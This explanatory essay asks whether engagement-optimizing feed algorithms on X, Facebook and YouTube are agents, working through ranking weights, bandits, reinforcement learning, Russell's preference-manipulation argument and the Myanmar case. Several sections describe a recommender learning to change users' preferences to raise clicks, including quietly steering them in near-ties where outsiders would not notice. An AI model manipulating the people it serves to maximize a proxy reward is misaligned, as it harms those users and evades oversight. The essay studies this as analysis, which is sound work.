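# Were engagement-optimizing feed algorithms already agents?

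## How a feed chooses what to show, and what the dispute is about

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, products) for each user, and a feed is the ordered list it produces. Feeds on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) determine much of what billions of people read and watch. The companies train these systems mostly on engagement, meaning recorded user behavior such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. They also track retention, which is whether a user returns after a day, a week or longer. Researchers disagree about whether such software is an agent, and much of the disagreement is about what the software computes and what its training rewards.

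Amazon deployed the first large and widely known recommendation algorithm in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000, according to an essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research center at Columbia University. Both used collaborative filtering, the logic of "customers who bought this also bought that". Social networks adopted recommendation algorithms about a decade later. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed by EdgeRank, a formula that engineers had written by hand. It combined an estimate of how much a user wanted to hear from the poster, a weight for the type of item and the item's age. Machine learning models then took over most of this estimation, learning from each user's record what that user tends to respond to, so engineers no longer decided that photos beat text.

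### From thousands of posts to one list

X is the easiest large feed to describe, because the company has published its code several times since March 2023. In August 2026 it added the working weights of its ranking formula and the code that trains its ranking model, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab. But Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version from the finished timeline back to its inputs and found 13 places where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release left out. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

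When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. Scoring every post on the service for every user would take far too long, so the system narrows the pool with methods that need less computation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) puts the pool at roughly 1,500 posts in the 2023 version, about half of them from accounts the user follows. Bekavac and Mayer put it at about 1,700 for 2025. In the 2026 version, a component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another named Phoenix searches the rest of the service. Phoenix turns the user and the posts into lists of numbers that reflect past behavior and uses them to find posts likely to match the user. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

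A neural network then predicts, for each remaining candidate, how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, report it and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code that its writer made with AI help, counts about sixty such predictions. A few are quantities rather than probabilities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, these models in essence predict a user's reaction to a post from how similar people have reacted to similar posts.

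To forecast how a user will respond to a post, the models draw on a very large record of past behavior. Somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos. The models are still poor at forecasting one person's response to one post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5 in 100. The forecasts are much better across many users and posts.

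The system then combines the predictions for each post into a single score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight the company gives that response. The feed shows the posts in order of score, with some adjustments.

In an invented example, a like has weight 1, a reply has weight 5, and a tap on "not interested" has weight −40. Three posts are candidates for the top of the screen.

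| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.26 |
| A stranger's political jibe | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.06 + 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.27 |
| A news report | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.11 |

The feed puts the jibe first, just ahead of the photo, although the user is less than a third as likely to like the jibe and six times as likely to reject it. If the platform lowers the reply weight from 5 to 4, the photo scores 0.24 and the jibe 0.18, so the photo moves ahead even though the predictions haven't changed. Li and Gao likewise separate predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth.

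X's real weights from August 2026, as Antipov lists them, include these:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by private message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

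Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action. The number of likes or reports a post has already collected does not enter the sum, and X added a comment to the code on August 14 to make this clear. The circulating claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) misread the weights, as did trade coverage such as Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, which described some of them as points per action. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, so the weight on reports has to be very large to affect the score noticeably. If a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a thousandth of that chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.01 to the score and the report term subtracts less than 0.005.

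Platforms often change these weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after the 2023 release. A reply had a weight of 13.5 in that release and 5 in August 2026. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by the X user Mick with help from the AI model Claude, covers a release from around the start of December 2026. It lists weights of 0.708 for a like, −55.72 for "not interested" and still 20 for a copied link.

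The Phoenix model scores each candidate post without reference to the others. Sorting by the raw sum would let one prolific author fill the screen, so X adjusts the scores afterwards. According to JOPR, an author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third keeps 43.75 percent, and later posts never keep less than 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent, which in the invented example would cut the stranger's jibe from 0.27 to about 0.20 and put the photo back on top. The system also occasionally lifts a little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, where more users will see it. A final step accepts slightly lower-scoring posts to add variety.

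Other large feeds use the same approach but differ in the details. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula, introduced in 2018, was also a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, counting a video that the user ignores as zero minutes.

### Why companies care about return visits

Every response in X's table is something a viewer does on seeing a post. The company wants people to keep coming back and to see advertisements when they do, but these goals give little guidance about which post to show one person at one moment. A click comes within seconds and is tied to a particular post, whereas a user who returns the next day has scrolled past dozens of posts, and nobody can easily tell which of them brought the user back. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute therefore treats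 engagement as a proxy for the company's goals, since an engaged user is more likely to return and to bring in advertising revenue.

Optimizing for a proxy can promote content that people dislike. Until 2012 YouTube optimized for the share of users who clicked on a video. Clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, so the company switched to watch time. Advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus thrive for a similar reason. Click rates on advertisements are so low that an ad counts as a success if even 0.1 percent of people click, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. The optimizer doesn't measure how many readers left the page in disgust, so a feed that gets clicks this way may be losing the people it depends on.

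One remedy is to correct the formula by hand. The same essay interprets Facebook's adjustment for closeness to the poster as an attempt to do this, favoring friends and family even if immediate engagement fell, to improve long-term satisfaction that the algorithm could not measure. Another remedy is to include return visits in the training signal. According to Yan's *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search*, Microsoft did this in a news recommender whose reward added a measure of user activity to clicks, at a low weight of 0.05. A reward that arrives days after the recommendation requires a different kind of training from the kind used to predict clicks.

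### Three ways to train the system

Supervised prediction is the plainest. Engineers collect past cases, each consisting of a user and context x (viewing history, device, time of day), an item a, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the user responded and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities p(x, a) fit the record, typically by minimizing the log loss over all cases:

loss = −Σ [ y log p(x, a) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x, a)) ]

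If the user did reply, the penalty is about 2.4 for a model that had put the chance at 0.09 and about 0.7 for one that had put it at 0.5. This objective rewards only accuracy. The weighted sum and the sort determine what the feed shows, and the same forecasts could be stored in a spreadsheet without selecting any posts.

A contextual bandit does choose. It is a learner that picks one action for the present situation, sees its reward r, and assumes that the action does not affect later situations. Once it has good estimates, it picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward:

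a* = argmaxₐ E[ r | x, a ]

A bandit gets rewards only for the items it shows, so it must sometimes show an item that does not look best to learn about it. A simple version picks at random a small share of the time. Netflix used contextual bandits to choose the picture that advertises each title on a member's home page. As Yan describes it, the context included the titles the member had played, the country and the time of day; the actions were the available pictures; and the reward was the number of minutes the member played the title after seeing the picture. Netflix wanted to avoid the delay of the usual process of collecting data, training and testing, during which members go without the better pictures. X's code also contains a bandit for choosing which little-seen post to try out, though JOPR found it off by default.

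Reinforcement learning, or RL, drops the assumption that actions leave later situations alone. The situation, which RL researchers call the state s, now includes whatever earlier recommendations have done to it, and the system learns to choose actions that maximize the expected sum of present and future rewards:

E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ] = E[ Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ ], for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a future reward counts relative to an immediate one. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much at γ = 0.9 and about 90 percent as much at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 the learner is myopic, meaning it maximizes only the immediate reward.

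Suppose the jibe leaves the user a little sour, so that each later visit yields a reward of 0.20, while after the photo each later visit yields 0.25. A myopic learner compares only the immediate rewards, 0.27 for the jibe and 0.26 for the photo, and shows the jibe. At γ = 0.9, the later visits have a total weight of 9 (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on), which gives the jibe 0.27 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.07 and the photo 0.26 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.51. The photo has the higher total at any γ above one sixth. Foresight favors the milder post here only because of the numbers chosen. If the jibe had made the user come back every night to argue, the same formula would have favored the jibe by a wide margin.

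### Learning from distant rewards without simulating the future

A system that maximizes future rewards sounds like a system that looks into the future. It need not be one, and the reason lies in the value function. The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for a system that takes action a in state s and then carries on with its policy, its rule for choosing actions. For the best possible policy, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows, s′:

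Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

A learner can use this equation to correct its estimates after every step it observes. In Q-learning, a standard method, it moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new evidence, with a step size α:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose a video service shows newcomers the first episode of a series. Watching it produces no reward, but they come back the next day and watch the second episode, which produces a reward of 1 and ends the sequence. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After one newcomer, the estimate for showing the second episode has risen to 0.5, and the estimate for the first is still 0. With the next newcomer, the first episode leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.5, so its own estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. After many newcomers, the estimates for the second and first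 episodes settle near 1 and 0.9. The first day's recommendation now gets credit for the return visit, although the system never represented a newcomer going home and coming back. When another newcomer arrives, the system compares the stored estimates for the available items and shows the item with the highest.

Policy-based methods don't even need the table of estimates. They make an action more likely in a given state when high total rewards have followed it. Google has used one of these methods, REINFORCE, for YouTube recommendations.

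Planning, in the strict sense, means comparing possible courses of action by predicting their outcomes before acting. A chess program plans when it searches through moves and replies. To plan, a feed would need a model of how its user changes from one item to the next, and it would run several sequences through that model before showing anything. Some RL systems contain such a model, but Q-learning and REINFORCE do not require one. Long-horizon optimization, which is training on rewards that arrive many steps after the action, can therefore produce behavior that looks farsighted in a system that does no planning. An observer who sees only the finished feed may be unable to tell whether the system plans. Writers on RL, by convention, call any learner that picks actions an "agent", whether or not it plans.

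The dispute is about whether feeds made from these parts were already agents in a more demanding sense. Some researchers hold that they were, in the sense that matters for harm. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how loosely people specify the task, how directly the system acts on the world, how far it pursues a goal, and how far ahead it plans. Others reply that most feeds only predict the user's next response and sort by that prediction, so they neither plan nor choose means. Choosing a means here is selecting an action because it has a further effect, such as a change in the user, that serves the goal. Still others place the agency in the company, whose staff set the weights, read the retention figures and decide which version to release.

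## The case that feeds were already agents in the sense that matters for harm

The best-known argument that feeds act on people, rather than merely serve them, comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considered an algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. He wrote that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what each user likes and show more of it. His reason was that the algorithm, "like any rational entity", learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximize its reward. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) traced their own work back to the sentence in which Russell gives this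 reason.

### Changing the user to raise the score

The argument has five steps, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. The company trains the algorithm to get as many clicks as possible.
2. What the algorithm shows people can change what they will click on later.
3. Some of these changes raise the click rate. It is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
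4. Training credits the algorithm with the clicks that follow such a change, so it learns to bring the change about.
5. The extra clicks outweigh what the algorithm gives up by not showing the user's present favorites.

Russell states the first three steps explicitly. The fourth is contained in the phrase about rational entities, and the fifth is implicit. From these steps he concluded that feeds had helped cause a resurgence of fascism and might yet bring about the end of NATO.

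The third step needs care because predictability alone doesn't benefit the algorithm. A user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable. The algorithm gains only if the user's interests narrow to content it can supply and the user clicks on that content more often than before.

An invented example shows what the last two steps require. Suppose a reader clicks on 30 percent of sports stories and 15 percent of political ones, and the feed shows one story per visit. Showing only politics for twenty visits would get the feed three fewer clicks, on average, than showing only sports. If the reader then clicked on 60 percent of political stories, the feed would recover those clicks in ten more visits and gain from then on. An algorithm that only compares the current click rates would keep showing sports. To learn to show politics first, an algorithm needs a training signal that credits the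 early political stories with the later clicks, and the gain has to be large enough to detect despite the noise in people's behavior. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, doubted that the gain was large enough for the algorithms then in use.

None of the five steps requires a mind, although the phrase "rational entity" suggests one. Q-learning could raise its estimate for the political stories, as it did for the first episode of a series, without any model of the reader. The argument does require the feed to choose a means, by favoring a story because of its effect on the reader. Sorting stories by the predicted chance of a click doesn't by itself meet that requirement.

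The two kinds of feed are also easy to confuse from the outside. If extreme political stories draw immediate clicks, a feed that ranks by those clicks will show many of them, and its users may drift toward the extremes even though the drift plays no part in the ranking. One way to separate the explanations is to imagine that extreme content left people as predictable as before. If Russell is right, training should then favor such content less. If training would favor it just as much, the change in the user does not explain why the feed shows it.

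Russell used the feed as an example of a wider problem. As Quanta Magazine (2020) summarized his view, a machine that optimizes a fixed reward function will inevitably end up misaligned with what people want, because nobody can list everything people care about and weight it all correctly. A reward based on clicks, for example, leaves out a user's interest in keeping their own opinions. The danger of that omission depends on how thoroughly the system optimizes and how much of the user's behavior it can affect, not on whether anyone calls it an agent.

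### How much agency a feed has

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman modeled recommender systems as agents in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), a year before Russell's book. They define an intelligent software agent as any program that one can describe as using a model of its environment to take actions that achieve its goals, while gathering information to update that model. A feed's environment includes the user's behavior. The program repeatedly picks an item, and the user's response each time determines the reward and helps correct the model.

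In the paper's simplified version, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) U(a, s′), summed over the possible outcomes s′

Here s is the present situation, a is an action, P is the probability that the action leads to outcome s′, and U is the value of that outcome to the agent. If a click is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the sum reduces to the probability that the user clicks. A program that sorts posts by that probability and retrains on the results therefore qualifies as an agent, as does a bandit algorithm. Burr and colleagues allow an agent to use a rule of thumb learned from feedback, since this can be just as effective as working through the outcomes of every possible action. They take no position on whether such programs are moral agents.

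With the threshold this low, nearly every modern feed is an agent, and the word no longer separates feeds that are likely to do harm from feeds that are not. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, do without a threshold. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions about how.
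- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in the loop.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both.

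These are rough grades on each characteristic for a ranker that sorts by predicted clicks, a contextual bandit, and a reinforcement learning system trained on retention.

| Characteristic | Click predictor plus sorting | Contextual bandit | RL trained on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Directness of impact | High | High | High |
| Goal-directedness | High, toward an immediate response | High, toward an immediate reward | High, toward later visits |
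| Long-term planning | Very low | Low | High as the paper defines it |

Facebook's hand-written EdgeRank formula would have scored low on underspecification. In X's current system, engineers still choose every weight and the discount for an author's second post, but they don't specify which posts will draw a reply from which user. An RL system trained on retention is more underspecified, because its engineers reward return visits without specifying which responses along the way are valuable. Even so, a ranking system's freedom is narrow because it can only select and order existing posts.

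Directness is high for all three, since no employee approves a feed before users see it. But that grade applies only to what users see. A riot happens only if readers act on what they have read, so a feed's influence on a riot is about as indirect as a newspaper's.

The definition of goal-directedness requires only that a system behave as if it pursued a goal. A click predictor on its own only makes forecasts, but once a sorting step puts the items most likely to be clicked first, the whole system behaves as if it pursued clicks. A household thermostat also acts directly and pursues a quantifiable target, however, so these two characteristics alone are weak evidence of agency. Chan and colleagues argue that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because their actions stay inside the factory and affect only the intended product. That description doesn't fit feeds. If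 ranking for clicks also alters what people believe, even a simple ranker affects something besides its intended product.

The three systems differ most in long-term planning, which the paper defines much more loosely than the strict sense of the term. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a model that forecasts which subscribers will cancel within a year has some of this characteristic even if it never selects anything. A bandit has a little, because it may show a picture of doubtful appeal now to make better choices later. An RL system trained on retention fully meets the definition even if it simulates nothing. A high grade therefore shows that a system was trained on long-term outcomes, but not that it compares possible futures. Readers who take "planning" in its everyday sense will overestimate what the paper establishes.

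Some real products fit the high grade. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had deployed RL-based recommenders by 2023, and they cite theoretical work and simulations in which such systems have an incentive to change users' preferences or beliefs. They add that even a simple predictor can, depending on how engineers train it, shift users' interests instead of improving its predictions, which they count as an increase in its agency.

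These grades cannot settle whether a feed is an agent, since the paper gives the characteristics no weights and sets no passing mark. The paper uses the term to counter the view that designers fully control what their systems do, while insisting that people remain responsible for the results. On this account, a feed with no bugs may still cause harm by doing its assigned task well in a way its engineers never specified.

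### Harm from many small decisions

Chan and colleagues argue that low-stakes decisions can add up to harms that are long-lasting and hard to reverse, so a feed isn't safe just because none of its decisions is as weighty as a judge's or a surgeon's. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States, though each rent it recommended may look unremarkable on its own.

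The scale of social media makes the same reasoning plausible for feeds. Facebook had almost three billion users when the paper appeared. If each of them saw 100 posts a day, the feed would make 300 billion placements daily, and if one placement in a million lastingly changed a reader's opinion, 300,000 opinions would change every day. Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented, but they show why a tiny effect per post can't be dismissed. The total depends heavily on the size of that effect, which is very hard to measure. Chan and colleagues call social media's role in polarization and poor mental health speculative, with evidence on both sides, and they recommend caution because of the scale.

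Small effects can also cancel out. If some posts make readers angrier and others calm them down, 300 billion placements might leave the population about as angry as before. The effects accumulate only if they tend in the same direction, which a shared objective can cause. Facebook or X applies the same formula to a vast number of people, so if angry posts draw replies almost everywhere, the formula will favor them almost everywhere.

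This argument doesn't require an algorithm to have foresight, and Chan and colleagues concede that many of the harms they discuss do not involve algorithms trained to act over long time horizons. Harm can also accumulate without optimization. Exhaust fumes harm a city through millions of trivial acts, though an engine optimizes nothing about the people who breathe them. Optimization adds a search, in which the system tries a lot of material on many people and keeps what gets a response, so it can find an effective irritant that no engineer thought of.

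Burr and colleagues sort the ways a recommender can influence a user, and most of them work immediately. A site that makes visitors sit through a promotional video before they reach what they came for is coercing them, if only mildly. Clickbait deceives them. A news site that offers an article its reader values in exchange for a click is trading, and the reader's benefit is a means to the site's own end. Nudging exploits a bias, such as by using an emotional picture or a preselected option. As evidence that nudges work, the paper cites experiments on 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to a person's personality drew up to 40 percent more clicks than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. At a click rate of 0.1 percent, a 40 percent increase would mean four more clicks per 10,000 viewers. Burr and colleagues also note that most companies did not use such fine-grained methods.

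Burr and colleagues treat lasting changes in users as side effects, which they call second-order effects. A system rewarded only for users' immediate actions may, over months, also change what those users believe or want, because people learn from what they see. A reader picks political articles that fit their views, the system offers more of the same, the reader's views adjust, and the next round of clicks is a little more extreme. Russell describes much the same drift, but for him changing the reader is a means to more clicks, whereas for Burr and colleagues the change can happen without anything in the system having selected for it. The reader changes in the same way under both explanations, so we can't tell from the harm alone which is right.

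The evidence Burr and colleagues offered in 2018 mostly concerned temptation. In a 2012 experiment, researchers trained a model on pairs of news articles from six outlets, including the BBC, to tell from the headlines and short descriptions which article had drawn more clicks. They used the preferences it inferred for the BBC's audience to rank 33 British and American outlets, and the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* came out above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that BBC readers may not look for tabloid material but find it hard to resist, so a system that learns from clicks would learn their weaknesses. They also cite usage data in which people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and 64 percent regretted it. This is decent evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people want, but it doesn't show that the feed changed what they want. They also say that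 the evidence on addiction was insufficient.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the agency claim to a much larger audience with *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay introducing the book, he stated its thesis that AI is an agent and not a tool. Feeds are his first example, and in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, he called them a "first taste" of what happens when people release an agent that makes decisions by itself. Companies gave the algorithms the task of increasing engagement, and the algorithms discovered that hatred, fear and greed hold people's attention, although nobody at Facebook or YouTube had told them to spread hatred.

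The central case is Myanmar, where hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, culminated in a massacre in 2017 and more than 700,000 people fled. In a passage reprinted in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari contrasts an abbot who sheltered Muslims from a mob with Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against them. Harari writes that the algorithms could have recommended cooking classes or sermons on compassion, but they "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

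The claim that Facebook's software promoted such material has serious support. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that the company's algorithms had "proactively amplified and promoted content" that incited hatred of the Rohingya from as early as 2012, as Fortune (2022) reported. For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was the only way to get online. Facebook's researchers had seen a similar effect elsewhere, saying in an internal presentation from 2016 that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups, though some of those people might have found the groups anyway. How much the feed contributed to the killing is much less certain. The journalist James Ball, reviewing *Nexus* for *The Spectator*, wrote that experts generally give Facebook a smaller part in the massacres than Harari does.

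The verb "decided" adds little to this evidence. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement must put an inflammatory post above a sermon if the post has the higher score. Harari is right that no person picked the post, but that is also true of feeds ordered by date or by a hand-written formula, and few people would call those agents. Facebook still used a hand-written formula in 2010, two years before the period Amnesty describes, so it is unclear how much of the early amplification came from software that had learned anything.

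A better reason for Harari's choice of word is that the algorithms did something their makers had neither asked for nor foreseen, which is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by underspecification. This reason fits the early years better than the later ones, because Amnesty also found that Facebook had received years of warnings, so by then the company could not claim to be surprised. Amnesty's case against Facebook required only that the software pushed certain posts to millions of people because those posts held attention, and that the company left it running.

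Treating a feed as something that pursues an objective is most useful for predicting what happens when a company tries to repair it. Suppose Facebook had deleted every post by one preacher but kept the same objective. A ranking model would have promoted whichever remaining posts drew the most engagement, quite possibly those of the preacher's imitators, and retraining would have taught it to recognize new ones. A ranker that optimizes only for the next click can adapt this way. A system that also learns from later visits may find replacements that increase engagement only after they have changed the reader, and moderators would find those harder to recognize because the individual posts need not stand out. A company can instead change the objective. When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, it removed the reward for every misleading thumbnail, including future ones.

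## The case that a myopic ranker does not plan or choose means

Russell's argument holds only if a feed favors a post because of what the post does to the reader. Critics reply that most feeds could not learn to do this, because they are myopic learners, which predict the user's next response to each post and sort the posts by that prediction.

A myopic learner has a discount factor γ of zero, so it never gives up a click now to get more clicks later. It also cannot learn that doing so would increase total clicks. If a political story makes a reader more interested in politics, the learner credits the extra clicks a month later to the stories shown then, rather than to the story that caused them.

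The ranker can also pick only from posts that other people have written, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't plan. A chess program has a fixed list of legal moves and can still play long combinations. With 1,500 candidate posts, there are more than 10³¹ ways to fill the first ten places of a feed, so a system that searched for sequences by their combined effect on a reader would have many to choose from. But X's ranking model scores each post separately, so it never compares sequences.

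A defender of the agency view could object that predicting the response to each post and picking the best is already a one-step plan. That seems fair, since the strict definition of planning sets no minimum length. But in a one-step plan, the click is both the goal and the only effect the system predicts, so the plan doesn't include changing the reader in a way that leads to later clicks.

### Giving up a click now for more clicks later

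A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of learner. At each step, a feed shows one of two items. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.4 and on item B with probability 0.1, but seeing B once permanently raises the probability of a click on A to 0.6. A might be a clip of cricket match highlights, and B a short introduction to cricket that plays whether or not the user clicks on it.

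Showing B costs the feed 0.3 expected clicks right away and gains it 0.2 at every later step. These are the expected totals:

| Number of steps | A every time | B once, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Showing B first pays only from three steps on. With unlimited steps and a discount factor γ, the totals are:

A every time: 0.4 / (1 − γ)

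B once, then A: 0.1 + 0.6γ / (1 − γ)

The second total is larger when 0.1(1 − γ) + 0.6γ > 0.4, which simplifies to γ > 0.6. The myopic learner compares 0.4 with 0.1 and always shows A.

More data would not help the myopic ranker. A bandit that occasionally tries B at random will change the user by accident. The user then clicks on A 60 percent of the time, so the bandit raises its estimate for A, but its estimate for B stays at 0.1. A Q-learner with γ = 0.9 can learn to show B first, provided its description of the user records whether B has already appeared. For a user who hasn't seen B, its estimates of total discounted clicks settle at 5.5 for showing B and 5.35 for showing A. The gap is small because a feed that shows A now can still show B at the next step.

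If a feed regularly shows posts with a lower chance of an immediate click and gets more clicks later as a result, that is evidence that it is choosing means, but far from conclusive evidence. Feeds also sacrifice immediate clicks for other reasons. Bandit algorithms do it to collect information, and X ranks some little-seen posts from small accounts higher because its engineers wrote a rule to do so. The sacrifice counts as a choice of means only if training favored it because of the later gain.

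The absence of a sacrifice is even weaker evidence. If the user clicked on B with probability 0.45, the myopic learner and the far-sighted one would both start with B and both would change the user, so a log of what they showed could not distinguish them. They can be told apart only when the choice with the highest present reward differs from the one that leads to the highest later reward.

### Whether changing people would pay

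Even a learner with a high γ will show B only if the later gain makes up for the earlier loss and stands out from the noise. Zach Freitas-Groff questioned both conditions in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021. He agreed with Russell that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but was surprised by the claim that feeds were already doing so. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain would be small compared with the noise and with the clicks a feed can get by serving people's existing tastes.

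Noise is the easier of these two obstacles for a large platform to overcome. Suppose seeing B raises the click rate for A only from 0.400 to 0.401. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference requires showing A nearly four million times to users who have seen B and as many times to users who haven't. A service with billions of users can collect that much data, though much less easily for any particular pair of posts.

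A more serious problem is that showing B still loses 0.3 clicks at once, and at a gain of 0.001 clicks per step, the feed needs 300 further steps to make up the loss. With discounting, showing B gives a higher discounted total of clicks only if γ is above about 0.9967. A learner with γ = 0.99, which most people would call far-sighted, would go on showing A, so the objection also applies to rankers that are far from myopic.

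The argument is weakest when two posts are nearly tied. If the user clicked on B with probability 0.3995, showing B instead of A would lose only 0.0005 expected clicks, and a single later showing of A would more than make up for that. A feed with over a thousand candidates probably has many near-ties. A far-sighted learner could then steer people while giving up so few clicks each time that an outsider wouldn't notice.

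In the comments, Ozzie Gooen pointed to stories of people whom cable news had made more extreme, and suggested that a feed could do the same by leading people to such programs. Freitas-Groff answered that news channels work through prolonged exposure. To match that, a feed would have to recommend video after video, and the clicks on those videos should then matter far more to its reward than any later change in the person's behavior. If a feed shows someone a hundred political videos, the hundred immediate responses are enough to explain why. This is a good argument against inferring a motive from a rabbit hole, but it doesn't show that the videos left the person unchanged.

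Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing what people want from telling them something new. He accepted that an algorithm has an incentive to introduce someone to a YouTube channel, since that may lead to many later clicks, but he didn't count this as changing preferences. Gooen thought the two were hard to tell apart, and asked which category political division over abortion would fall into. The distinction matters more for judging harm than for judging agency, since a feed that shows the cricket introduction to get clicks on the highlights has chosen a means even if the user has only learned the rules.

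To test whether a feed works this way, Freitas-Groff suggested exposing one group of people to a recommender and keeping another away from it, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. A commenter, reallyeli, replied that the result would not explain why the algorithm had shown what it did, and proposed giving the algorithm a choice between an item with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that polarizes the people who click. This is essentially the choice between A and B.

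This commenter also proposed the test in which extreme content leaves people as predictable as before, and guessed that training would favor such content just as much, because it also gets clicks in the short term. Sam Clarke had objected that if changing users is a good way to minimize the training loss, it doesn't matter whether the model does it "intentionally". The test doesn't depend on intention, since it concerns only why training produced this model.

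The two-item example shows how the test would work in a simulation. In one simulated population, B raises the click rate for A to 0.6, and in the other it has no effect. A learner with γ = 0.9 learns to show B first where B has this effect and only A where it doesn't. A myopic learner shows A in both populations. A company can't switch off the effect of political content on real people, but it could approximate the test by training two versions of its feed on the same users, one with γ set to zero, and comparing what they show.

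### Where accounts of agency draw the line

The critics' argument establishes that a myopic ranker lacks one ability. Whether that makes it a non-agent depends on what agency requires.

Catalogs of AI agents don't help much with this question. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists 67 agentic systems from 2024 and treats such systems as built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. It uses the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues but narrows long-term planning to mean reasoning about how to approach a problem, constructing a plan and carrying it out step by step. A recommender that learned by Q-learning meets the original definition but not this one.

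The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), has even stricter criteria. It covers 30 general-purpose products, and to qualify, a system must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. Nearly all of the products depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the list on the AI Agent Index (2025) website includes no feed or ranking algorithm. This is only weak evidence that feeds are not agents, because the index also leaves out agents that can only write code, and Staufer and colleagues expressly decline to define "agent".

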